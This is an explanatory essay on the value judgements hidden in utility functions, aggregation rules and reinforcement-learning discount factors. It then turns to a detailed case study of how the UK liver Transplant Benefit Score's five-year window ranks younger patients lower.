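# Value judgements in utility functions and time discounting for AI systems

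## What must be decided before a machine can maximise expected utility

An AI system that chooses between actions has to compare their possible outcomes. The usual method, which AI researchers took from decision theory, gives each possible outcome a number called its utility, which is higher for better outcomes. The system then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Where consequences spread over time, designers add further numbers that set how much a later consequence counts relative to an earlier one. Decision theory explains how to calculate with these numbers, but the numbers themselves come from people, whether engineers, officials, companies, or the users whose choices a system learns from. People who know the facts still disagree about what the numbers should be, both in a formula that ranks patients waiting for a liver and in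 a program that orders the posts in a social media feed.

Written out, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ)

where o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes, each p is the probability of that outcome if the system takes action *a*, and u, the utility function, is the rule that gives each outcome its number. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, describe a delivery robot that can take a short way past some stairs or a long way with less risk of an accident. It can also wear protective pads or go without. They ask students for reasonable utilities for the eight possible outcomes.

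If the robot without pads has an accident on 20 per cent of short trips and 5 per cent of long ones, and severe damage scores 0 while a quick, safe trip scores 100, the short way has an expected utility of 80. If a slow, safe trip scores 80, the long way comes to 76 and the robot takes the short way past the stairs. If a slow, safe trip scores 90, the long way comes to 85.5 and the robot takes that instead. The choice between 80 and 90 depends on how much the person waiting for the parcel minds waiting and how much that should matter, not on any measurement of the robot or the stairs.

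### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives

Why should one number per outcome be enough? The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In Poole and Mackworth's version the preferences must satisfy six conditions:

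- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Monotonicity: a larger chance of the better outcome beats a smaller one.
- Continuity: for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- Decomposability: a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts only through its final probabilities.
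- Substitutability: swapping an outcome for an equally good one changes nothing.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. If an agent that has C will pay to swap it for B, and will then swap B for A and A for C, it ends up with C again and less money. A trader can repeat the cycle.

If the preferences satisfy the conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Replacing every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome.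 That chance equals the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, so a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for it.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) states that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, which means multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, although we can meaningfully say that the difference in utility between a broken parcel and a late one is twice the difference between a late one and a prompt one.

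The theorem does not select the preferences. A robot satisfies all six conditions whether its owner minds damage or delay more. The theorem also gives no one a reason to satisfy the conditions. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* calls it "descriptive rather than prescriptive", because it shows only that an agent which obeys the axioms maximises the expected value of something. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* says that readers who accept the axioms should accept the consequences, and that readers who dislike the consequences should ask which axiom to give up. Some philosophers would give up completeness and leave certain options unranked. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, counts it as an advantage that utility functions can express any complete and transitive preferences, including those behind ethical rules, and can settle cases where the rules conflict.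 That seems right, but utility functions that can express every consistent ethics do not help in choosing one.

Before anyone can run the calculation, then, someone has to settle at least the following:

- what counts as an outcome, and which of its features go into the description
- how much of one good makes up for the loss of another
- how utility grows as the amount of a good grows
- how much later outcomes count, and whether there is a horizon, a time after which they count for nothing or for little
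- whose preferences enter
- how to combine them when they differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism also does not specify whether the probabilities measure someone's confidence, objective chances, or the confidence that the evidence warrants.

### Outcomes, weights and the curve of utility

The designer must first decide how to describe outcomes, because a machine treats two outcomes as equal if they differ only in something the description leaves out. In the textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, the axioms allow only outcomes and their probabilities to matter, so if an agent enjoyed gambling, the enjoyment would have to be part of the outcome. The same applies to more important things, such as harm to people. If the delivery robot's outcomes record only damage, weight and time, a trip in which it knocks over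 a pedestrian but isn't damaged itself counts as a good trip.

Once the features are chosen, designers often score each one from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and add up the weighted scores. Poole and Mackworth define a feature's weight as the change in total utility when that feature goes from its worst value to its best while the others stay the same. A weight therefore depends on the feature's range. If the worst possible delay is an hour rather than ten minutes, punctuality needs a larger weight to express the same preferences, and "safety has twice the weight of speed" means almost nothing without the ranges. Adding the scores also assumes that a feature makes the same difference whatever the values of the others, which can easily be false. For example, fast delivery is worth little if the parcel arrives crushed.

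The shape of a machine's utility function determines how it behaves under risk. Suppose a machine must choose between a certain 100 and a gamble with equal chances of 300 and nothing. If utility is linear (u(x) = x), the certain option scores 100 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 300 = 150, so the machine gambles. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain option scores 10 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 17.32 = 8.66, so the machine takes the 100. To this machine, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 75, because the square root of 75 is 8.66.

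Both machines agree about the probabilities and the prizes. They differ over diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. On the square-root curve the first 100 units add 10 to utility, and the next 200 add only 7.3 between them. Among curves of the form x to the power *k*, the choice turns at *k* of about 0.63, and neither logic nor the data of the problem puts *k* on one side or the other. The nature of the good helps somewhat. For one person's money a falling curve is plausible, because the second hundred goes on less urgent things than the first. If the units are lives saved, many people would deny that the two-hundredth counts for less than the first. (People may also dislike risk as such, beyond anything in this curve.)

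### Rewards that arrive over time

Much of AI deals with sequences of decisions, and here the vocabulary shifts. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a number that it receives after each step, the reward. The designer writes the reward function that produces these numbers, and training pushes the agent towards a large discounted sum of them:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

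The discount factor, gamma (γ), is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The return, G, is the sum of the discounted rewards. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there on, given its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. An agent that maximises expected return also maximises expected utility, if the outcomes are whole histories and the utility of each history is its return.

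Reward and utility have different origins. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, describes his subject as people's preferences and the assumptions that allow a useful numerical representation of them. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the reward in reinforcement learning is a known function that someone specified from outside, whereas an economist has to infer utility from people's choices. A high reward is evidence of a good outcome only if the designer wrote a good reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask their students whether one number per step can capture a goal at all, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

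Rawat's running example, in which a manager can keep or replace a bus engine, shows the difference between reward and value. Keeping a low-mileage engine gives a reward of 1 and a 50 per cent chance that it moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine gives 0.2, and replacing either gives −0.5 and brings back low mileage. For a high-mileage engine, keeping gives the larger immediate reward, but at a gamma of 0.9 replacing has the higher value, 4.31 against 4.08, because it leads to larger rewards later. Solving the same equations for other gammas shows that below about 0.61 the best policy is to keep a high-mileage engine forever.

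Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 now or 30 after 20 steps. With a discount factor, gamma, of 0.9, the later reward is worth 30 × 0.9²⁰, or about 3.6, so the agent takes the 10, but at 0.99 it is worth about 24.5, so the agent waits. The choice changes at a gamma of about 0.947, where 30 × gamma²⁰ equals 10.

Such tipping points are the general pattern. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, recount a result from 1966 for problems with finitely many states and actions. The possible values of gamma divide into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval the same policy stays optimal. A designer who moves gamma from 0.95 to 0.96 may change nothing, or may cross a boundary and get a machine that follows a different policy. Above the last boundary, one policy remains optimal for every gamma up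 to 1.

The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Despite the name, rewards beyond the horizon still count. When γ is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step.

These figures can't be interpreted without knowing how long a step is, because gamma applies per step. A step may be a twentieth of a second in a video game or a day in a warehouse. At a gamma of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps, which is just over a minute if each step is a second and most of a lifetime if each is a year. Suppose the agent above has a gamma of 0.96. It waits for the 30, which is worth 13.3 when discounted over 20 steps. If an engineer doubles the rate at which the agent makes decisions without changing gamma, the same delay takes 40 steps, the later reward is worth 5.9,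 and the agent takes the 10. To keep the same discounting over time, the engineer would have had to replace gamma with its square root, about 0.98.

Economists avoid this problem by quoting a yearly discount rate *r*, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + r) per year. A gamma of 0.99 with yearly steps is a discount rate of about 1 per cent. With daily steps, the same gamma leaves a reward one year away with 2.6 per cent of its weight, which is a yearly discount rate in the thousands of per cent. Confusingly, some course notes, including slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), call gamma itself the discount rate.

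### Three reasons for discounting

One reason to set gamma below 1 is a preference for having things earlier. Rawat describes this as the interpretation in economics, where the discount factor measures how willing a person is to trade present for future consumption, and where Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from axioms about impatience and consistency. Dewanto and Gallagher relate gamma to interest rates and note that a gamma of 0.9 matches a rate of about 11 per cent per step. When a machine acts for other people, a gamma justified this way has to reflect somebody's preference, so one can ask whose preference it is.

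The chance that the process ends is a different reason to discount. Suppose an agent has no impatience but faces a 10 per cent chance at every step that someone switches it off or its motor fails. Its chance of lasting 20 steps is 12.2 per cent, so a promised 30 is worth about 3.6, the same figure as before. Dewanto and Gallagher give the general result that if the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, the expected undiscounted total equals the expected discounted sum. Here γ is a factual estimate that one can check against failure records. They also note that a single γ cannot describe a risk that depends on what the agent does. For example, a robot that keeps taking the stairs will break sooner than one that avoids them.

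Uncertainty about the risk also changes the discount function. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers an agent that has a spread of beliefs about the rate at which the process tends to end. Averaging over those beliefs gives a hyperbolic discount function, which falls steeply at first and slowly later. If the rate is known to be 0.1 per step, the chance of lasting 20 steps is 13.5 per cent. Under one natural spread of beliefs with the same average, the chance is one third, so the agent is indifferent between 10 now and 30 received 20 steps later.

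The remaining reason for discounting is mathematical convenience. Without it, a task with no fixed end can have an infinite total reward, and two infinite totals give no basis for choosing between them. With bounded rewards and a gamma below 1, the return stays finite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the step-by-step calculation of values also converges on a single answer. Each sweep of the calculation multiplies the error by gamma or less, so guaranteeing a reduction to a hundredth takes about 44 sweeps at 0.9 and nearly 460 at 0.99. A lower gamma is therefore more convenient, for reasons unrelated to how much the future matters. Dewanto and Gallagher instead favour maximising the average reward per step, which is always finite. The drawback is that any one-off reward, whether 10 now or 30 later, averages out to zero over an endless run.

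In practice people often leave the reason for discounting unstated. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) introduces the discount factor, gamma, as a possible preference for immediate rewards and, one sentence later, as a mathematical necessity. Rawat says that reinforcement learning researchers often treat gamma as a tuning parameter for the user to set. But an agent whose designer picked 0.9 because it helped training converge will still choose a reward of 10 now over 30 later, just as it would if the designer had judged future rewards to be worth that much less.

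The weight need not fall by the same proportion at each step either, although most other patterns lead an agent to abandon plans that it earlier judged best. Pitis argues that nobody has established that a fixed gamma suits general-purpose agents, and offers a counterexample. A walker follows a cliff for ever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively, and may jump down a level but never climb back. These preferences seem sensible, but no three-state model with a fixed gamma reproduces them. With gamma at 0.9, the rewards that fit the best course of action rank two of the paths in the wrong order. Pitis proposes a discount factor that varies with the situation and the action, and may sometimes exceed 1.

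### Whose preferences, and how to combine them

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. With several principals, the designer needs an aggregation rule, a method that turns their preferences or utilities into one ranking. If the rule adds utilities, the ranking can depend on the scale chosen for each person, which is arbitrary. Suppose Ann gives option X a utility of 1 and option Y a utility of 0, while Ben gives X 0.2 and Y 0.8. The sum favours X, by 1.2 to 0.8. By the theorem, doubling Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1.4 for X and 1.6 for Y, so Y wins. The designer could require everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, but then a person with a mild preference has as much say as one whose health is at stake, and mathematics cannot settle whether that is fair.

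Economists have long disputed whether utilities derived from gambles mean anything outside gambling. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) collects some of their views. Leonard Savage warned against confusing the von Neumann-Morgenstern function with the older notion of utility without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Peter Wakker replied, in effect, that theorists who trade such utilities between players in a game already rely on the wider meaning, and that this is as disputable as using them to measure welfare. Any designer who adds up different people's utilities takes a side in this dispute, usually without noticing.

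A technical choice is value-laden when facts and logic don't settle it and it favours some people or ends over others. The choice between a utility scale of 0 to 1 and one of 0 to 100 is open but not value-laden, because rescaling everyone's utilities together changes no decision. The accident rate on the stairs does affect decisions, but it isn't value-laden because people can measure it by counting accidents. The weights, the curve, a preference-based gamma and the aggregation rule meet both conditions. One should also expect reasonable disagreement about them, meaning disagreement that remains among informed people who argue in good faith. Two engineers who disagree about how often a motor fails can test motors, but more testing may not resolve a disagreement about how much of everyone's time is worth a small risk to one pedestrian.

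Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning brings with it a whole moral theory, a crude utilitarianism on which the right act is always the one that yields the most pleasure. The parallel is looser than she suggests. Utilitarians add up welfare across people, while a reinforcement learner adds up a single reward number across time steps, and designers can set that number to penalise broken promises as readily as to reward pleasure. But she is right that both the utilitarian and the designer must decide what utility consists in, how far ahead to look, and whether everyone's interests weigh the same, and that people contest all of these.

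### How far today's systems maximise expected utility

Some programs do the calculation more or less literally. A chess engine, for example, looks ahead, scores positions and picks the move with the best result. Agents trained by reinforcement learning maximise in a looser sense. During training, an algorithm adjusts them towards a higher expected return. In the usual sequence, as Rawat describes it, developers then freeze the parameters. The finished system executes the policy that the reward function shaped, and may never compute a return again.

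Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then commonly fine-tune them on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. Nothing in this procedure requires the finished model to calculate expected utility, though it might still behave as if it did. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, quote a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that language models conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as they become more capable. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues question whether this is surprising, given that developers train the models on methods built around those axioms. This is a fair explanation of the finding, but it doesn't refute it. Consistency alone would also leave open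 which preferences the models have.

Smart and colleagues also measured how common the framework is in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They found that 87 per cent of the papers in their sample used utility maximisation, "implicitly or explicitly", as part of the technical method. To build the sample, they started with four heavily cited papers on training language models and other agents with human feedback. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, then discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. At least two co-authors scored each paper against a list of questions.

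The figure describes this sample better than it describes the field. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same technique. Smart and colleagues call the result unsurprising because utility maximisation is built into that technique. The scoring also involved judgement. Raters agreed on this question 84 per cent of the time, but nearly every paper got a yes, so two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.365.

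Other results from the same review bear more directly on the choices the theorem leaves open. Of the papers reviewed, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. In 91 per cent, no particular group of people was named as the one whose values the system should follow.

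## A five-year limit in the UK's liver allocation score

Since 20 March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults in the United Kingdom who are waiting for a liver from a deceased donor. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, adopted it to replace a system that offered each liver first to the local transplant centre, where doctors usually gave it to the sickest suitable patient. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. It counts only the next five years, so any years of life that a transplant adds after that do not affect a patient's rank.

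The score is a statistical ranking rule, not a learning agent. It receives no reward signal, and it changes only when statisticians refit it to newer records. It still ranks patients by expected benefit. Each outcome is a length of life, and its utility is the number of years lived before the cut-off.

The score allocates only some donated livers. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force since October 2025, it applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Super-urgent patients, some children and people who need several organs take priority for these livers. Livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first ninety months,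 and 2,389 livers that went to patients the score had put forward.

### The area between two survival curves

The score uses two models. The first predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, based on age, type of disease, blood results and similar facts. The second predicts how long the patient would survive after a transplant, and also considers facts about the donor, such as age and whether they had diabetes. Both are Cox proportional hazards models, which are standard in medical statistics. They start from a survival curve for an average patient and multiply the risk of death by a factor for each characteristic. This produces a curve showing the individual patient's probability of being alive at each future date.

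NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from shortly before the launch, defines the score as the difference between the areas under these two curves over a five-year interval. In symbols,

B = ∫₀⁵ T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ W(t) dt

where T(t) is the probability of being alive t years from now with this liver, and W(t) is the same probability without a transplant. The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average number of years that such a patient lives out of those five. If everyone survives the whole period, it is 5. If half die at once and the other half survive throughout, it is 2.5.

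At one point in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as predicting each patient's likelihood of surviving five years. This differs from the area under the survival curve because it would treat a patient who dies after a month the same as one who dies after four years and eleven months. The area gives them 0.1 and 4.9 years.

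Subtracting one area from the other gives the years of life a patient would gain from a transplant. Suppose a planner has one liver and wants the people on the list to live as many years as possible in total. Giving the liver to a patient replaces that patient's waiting-list years with post-transplant years and leaves everyone else's years unchanged, so the total is largest when the liver goes to the patient who would gain the most. This reasoning assumes that a year counts the same whoever lives it, and that the patients who miss this liver never get another one. The second assumption is clearly false for many of them, which matters for the defence of the score below.

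### What the cut-off does to a young patient

In an invented example, the models predict that a young woman will live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, so her score is 1.0. For an older man, they predict 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, so he scores 2.8 and gets the liver. Over their whole lifetimes, the transplant would give her 40 extra years and him 12, so she would rank first if the score counted all those years.

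She gains 39 years after the five-year mark and he gains 9.2. If each of those later years counted for more than about 6 per cent of a year within the first five, she would rank above him instead.

The score also has a ceiling because it counts only the next five years. If the waiting-list model expects a patient to live 3.5 of those years without a transplant, she can't score above 1.5, however well the operation goes. A better prognosis without a transplant lowers this ceiling, and any years she would live after year five don't raise it.

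A discount factor would reduce the weight of later years gradually, but the liver score gives full weight to the last day of the fifth year and none to the day after. The five-year window also moves forward over time, because the system recalculates the score whenever a liver becomes available. A death that a transplant would prevent five and a half years from now counts for nothing today but will count in a year, even if nobody learns anything new about the patient. Probably few people, if any, think the value of years of life follows this pattern.

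### Why the window is five years long

The designers seem to have chosen the five-year limit for a practical reason. Narayanan and colleagues quote the explanation that for five years of follow-up "data were readily available", while for longer periods they were not. This fairly described the records at the time. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant dated November 2021, says the original post-transplant model used 3,484 transplants from 2006 to 2012, with data extracted in July 2014. By then, a patient who had a transplant in early 2006 had about eight years of follow-up, and one who had a transplant in late 2012 had less than two.

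Missing data about the sixth year makes the benefit in that year uncertain, but it doesn't make the expected benefit zero. The statisticians accepted this when they modelled survival on the waiting list. Few people are still waiting after two years, so the records contain little data on years three to five. For the revision of the score, the working group looked at other registries and estimated a clinically plausible curve for those years. It could have estimated survival from year six onwards in a similar way, though with more error. By the time of the revision, some post-transplant records also went back about fifteen years, but both models still stopped at five.

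The allocation policy defines transplant benefit as the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular liver and without a transplant, and it sets no time limit. The five-year limit therefore makes the score narrower than what its designers said they wanted to measure. Narayanan and colleagues call this a target-construct mismatch, where the target is what a model predicts and the construct is what people care about. They consider some mismatch almost unavoidable in predictive systems. Even if they are right, someone chose the five-year limit, and that choice moved livers from one group of patients to another.

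The choice of benefit was based on a simulation in which the working group compared four ways of allocating 629 donors' livers among 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013. In the table below, "utility" means survival after the operation, as transplant doctors use the word, not the general sense used so far.

| Allocation rule | Died or left the list as too ill | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
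| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule did only slightly better than the need rule. Both led to the same number of deaths and removals, and the benefit rule added 75 patient-years, or 1.4 per cent. The totals are also suspiciously low, at about 4.1 years per patient for the benefit rule, when many transplant recipients live for decades. The simulation therefore probably stopped counting at around five years too. If it did, it could not show how much the limit disadvantaged younger patients.

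A patient group raised the problem in March 2015, while NHS Blood and Transplant was still consulting on the scheme. Martine Walmsley replied for PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease whose only curative treatment is a transplant. Walmsley (2015), in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, agreed that transplant benefit was the best model in principle, but objected that stopping at five years understates the gain for younger patients, who lose more expected years of life if they die. She added that long waits keep younger people from starting a career or a family, and asked for at least three scheduled checkpoints in the first five years at which the rules could change. In May 2015 the Liver Advisory Group, which sets the rules, approved benefit-based offering in principle, and the scheme that started in 2018 kept the five-year limit.

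### How the score treats patients of different ages

Younger patients already waited longer than older ones before 2018, and the gap has widened since, according to Age Discrimination Info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. But waiting times alone are weak evidence of unfairness, because patients who survive longer without a transplant can also wait longer, and equal waits were never among the scheme's aims. Comparing patients who are equally ill is a better test.

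*The Lancet Healthy Longevity* published such a comparison in 2024. The researchers took blood results and ages from patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, combined them with representative synthetic data, and calculated what the score would have predicted. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. Both groups had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the older British severity measure, which uses a handful of blood results. Two versions of MELD, the American equivalent, also showed no difference by age.

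The benefit scores were very different:

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant, out of five years | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. The two groups are about 600 days apart in predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 days apart in predicted survival after one. Five years is 1,826 days, so a younger patient with the median waiting-list prediction can't score above 965, even if predicted to survive the full five years after a transplant. The median older patient scores 1,317. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while they were still too well to qualify for the list, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very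 severe disease, to reach the same score.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted post-transplant survival is around 4.5 years for nearly everyone and hardly affects the order. This seems right, and the 2013 simulation, in which need and benefit performed almost identically, supports it. That is awkward, because the scheme was promoted mainly as an advance in taking survival after the transplant into account.

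In November 2023 the *Financial Times* published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned of the score by accident and found that she could not appeal against it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The modelling study supports a somewhat weaker claim, that younger patients usually have to be much sicker than older ones. Trivedi's statement also applies only to the score, and doctors can still give a young patient one of the livers that go to centres.

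Whether older patients die so much sooner than younger patients with the same blood results is a factual question, separate from how many years should count. It is hard to answer because doctors gave livers to the sickest patients under the old rules, so patients dropped out of the waiting-list records just as their risk of death was rising. The statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but the methods paper reports that this led to wide confidence intervals. The 2024 study also lists limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data among its limitations. If the model exaggerates the effect of age, younger patients lose out through both the wrong prediction and the cut-off, and a longer window would correct only the cut-off.

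### The fault in the scoring of cancer patients

A separate fault affected people with liver cancer. The statisticians had fitted one waiting-list model to patients with cancer and another to patients without it. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the two models were inconsistent. Changing only "no cancer" to "cancer" in a patient's record raised the predicted survival without a transplant. Higher predicted survival on the list lowers the score, and for about three years cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score.

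The scheme's monitoring committee had already seen how few offers these patients received, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group. It ran 14 simulations, which showed that the predictions depended heavily on which year of registration was the baseline. The group also had very little cancer data beyond two years. NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the estimates in October 2022. The new ones were also odd in one respect, because in the working group's model being in hospital nearly halved the risk of death for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero in May 2023, presumably for this reason.

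Neither correction required settling an ethical question, because no one believes that having a tumour or being in hospital makes a person with liver failure live longer. The five-year limit does raise one, because survival data can show how many years fall outside the window but not whether those years should count.

### The case for the score

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared registry data from before and after the change. They found significantly lower mortality on the waiting list in the first two years and better survival counted from the day of listing, with no harm to survival after transplants. The critics of the score who wrote the 2024 age study accept that it reduced short-term deaths on the list and evened out death rates between age groups. Older patients had been dying at a higher rate,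 so sending them more livers corrected an existing inequality.

The improvement is less clear over a longer period. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The scheme also replaced local sharing with national sharing on the day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change accounts for part of the early improvement, but the before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of the score.

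Transplant doctors also defended the score against the criticism about cancer in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues, they stressed the lower mortality on the list and argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If that is correct, a low score for such a patient may sometimes be right, though for the wrong reason. It doesn't explain why having cancer increased the model's prediction of how long a person would live.

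The best argument for putting the older patient first is that livers keep arriving, so a patient who can safely wait may get the next one. The invented pair shows this if we add a second liver that will arrive some months later. The young woman has a 90 per cent chance of living to receive it, and the older man has a 50 per cent chance. Treating him first gives 12 + 0.9 × 40 = 48 expected extra years, while treating her first gives 40 + 0.5 × 12 = 46. So even someone who counts every year of both lifetimes, not just the first five, should treat the older man first if the young woman's chance of surviving until the second liver arrives is above 85 per cent.

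The weak point is the assumption that she gets the second liver. New patients keep joining the list, and if another older patient with a score of 2.8 has arrived by then, she loses again. She may move up only once she has become much sicker. Waiting also does harm that the score doesn't count. One patient who had a transplant at 39, after more than three years on the list, described being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. Walmsley pointed out that for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a longer wait also means longer exposure to the risk of cancer.

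Some people would put the most urgent patients first regardless of the total benefit, because they think a person who will die within months has a stronger claim than one who will die within years. That is a respectable view, but anyone who holds it should rank patients openly by need, which the 2013 simulation suggests would reduce the total benefit very little. The view doesn't justify using a score that is presented as a measure of how many years a transplant adds.

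### Three remedies and what they assume about fairness

Counting more years is the remedy closest to the scheme's stated purpose. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations to an official review of the scheme, asks NHS Blood and Transplant to consider putting more emphasis on life-years beyond the five-year cap, now that more data exist. This approach treats fairness as giving every year of life the same weight, no matter who lives it. It would greatly help the young patient in the example but hurt many people in their sixties, who could object that the health service now values them less because they have less time left. It would also mean forecasting survival twenty or thirty years ahead using data from patients who had their operations under older methods. A window of ten or fifteen years would reduce both problems, but someone would still have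 to justify the length chosen.

Narayanan and colleagues also suggest constraining the result. The system would pick the recipients with the highest scores, subject to a rule that each age group receives a certain share of livers. Fairness would then depend on each group's share, and choosing the shares is difficult. For example, young adults might get a share equal to their share of the waiting list or to their share of the people expected to die on it, and these two shares differ.

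The scheme already has a constraint of this kind for another group. Patients with certain rarer conditions, known as variant syndromes, are not ranked by the score. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, a random draw gives it to this group with a probability of 10 per cent (3 per cent at launch), and within the group the patient who has waited longest comes first. NHS Blood and Transplant bases the probability on the group's share of new registrations. A quota for young adults would therefore fit the existing scheme, although it would mean treating an age group as a category with its own claim to livers.

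The third proposal is to leave age out of the models, so that two patients with the same disease and the same blood results have an equal claim, whatever their ages. The American and Eurotransplant systems do not prioritise by age. The rule is easy to explain to the public, but Narayanan and colleagues dislike it, because deleting a sensitive variable from a model often fails to remove the bias and can make things worse. Age predicts death, so leaving it out would make the predictions less accurate for both young and old patients. In the Edinburgh data, it would bring the two groups' scores closer together by ignoring the older patients' higher predicted risk of dying soon. The five-year limit would remain, so the younger patients' additional decades would still not count.

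None of these changes would capture the misery of waiting. The patient organisations also want quality of life to count, though they admit that it is hard to compare across diseases. Narayanan and colleagues point out that weighting years by quality also tends to rank disabled people lower. Other considerations are even harder to turn into numbers. Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that patients found the age pattern especially unfair because younger people were often born with their disease, while older people more often developed theirs through drinking or other choices. To act on that intuition, a committee would have to set a penalty for drinking.

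### Whether the limit still applies

The five-year limit appears to have still been in force in autumn 2025, more than ten years after Walmsley's objection. The seven patient organisations described it as current in April 2025. The October 2025 monitoring report lists two changes to the score since its launch, new estimates in 2022 and the removal of the hospital factor in 2023, and neither altered the five-year window. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks ordinary adult patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

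The five-year limit may not last much longer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announces that the committee reviewing the scheme has finished its work, and names Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 paper that exposed the cancer fault. In *NLOS*, a response to the committee's recommendations, the charity PSC Support endorses those that address the disadvantage its patients face. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR*, a late-2025 paper for the Liver Advisory Group, lists evaluating and implementing any changes the review requires as continuing work for the statisticians. It is uncertain whether those changes will include a longer window.

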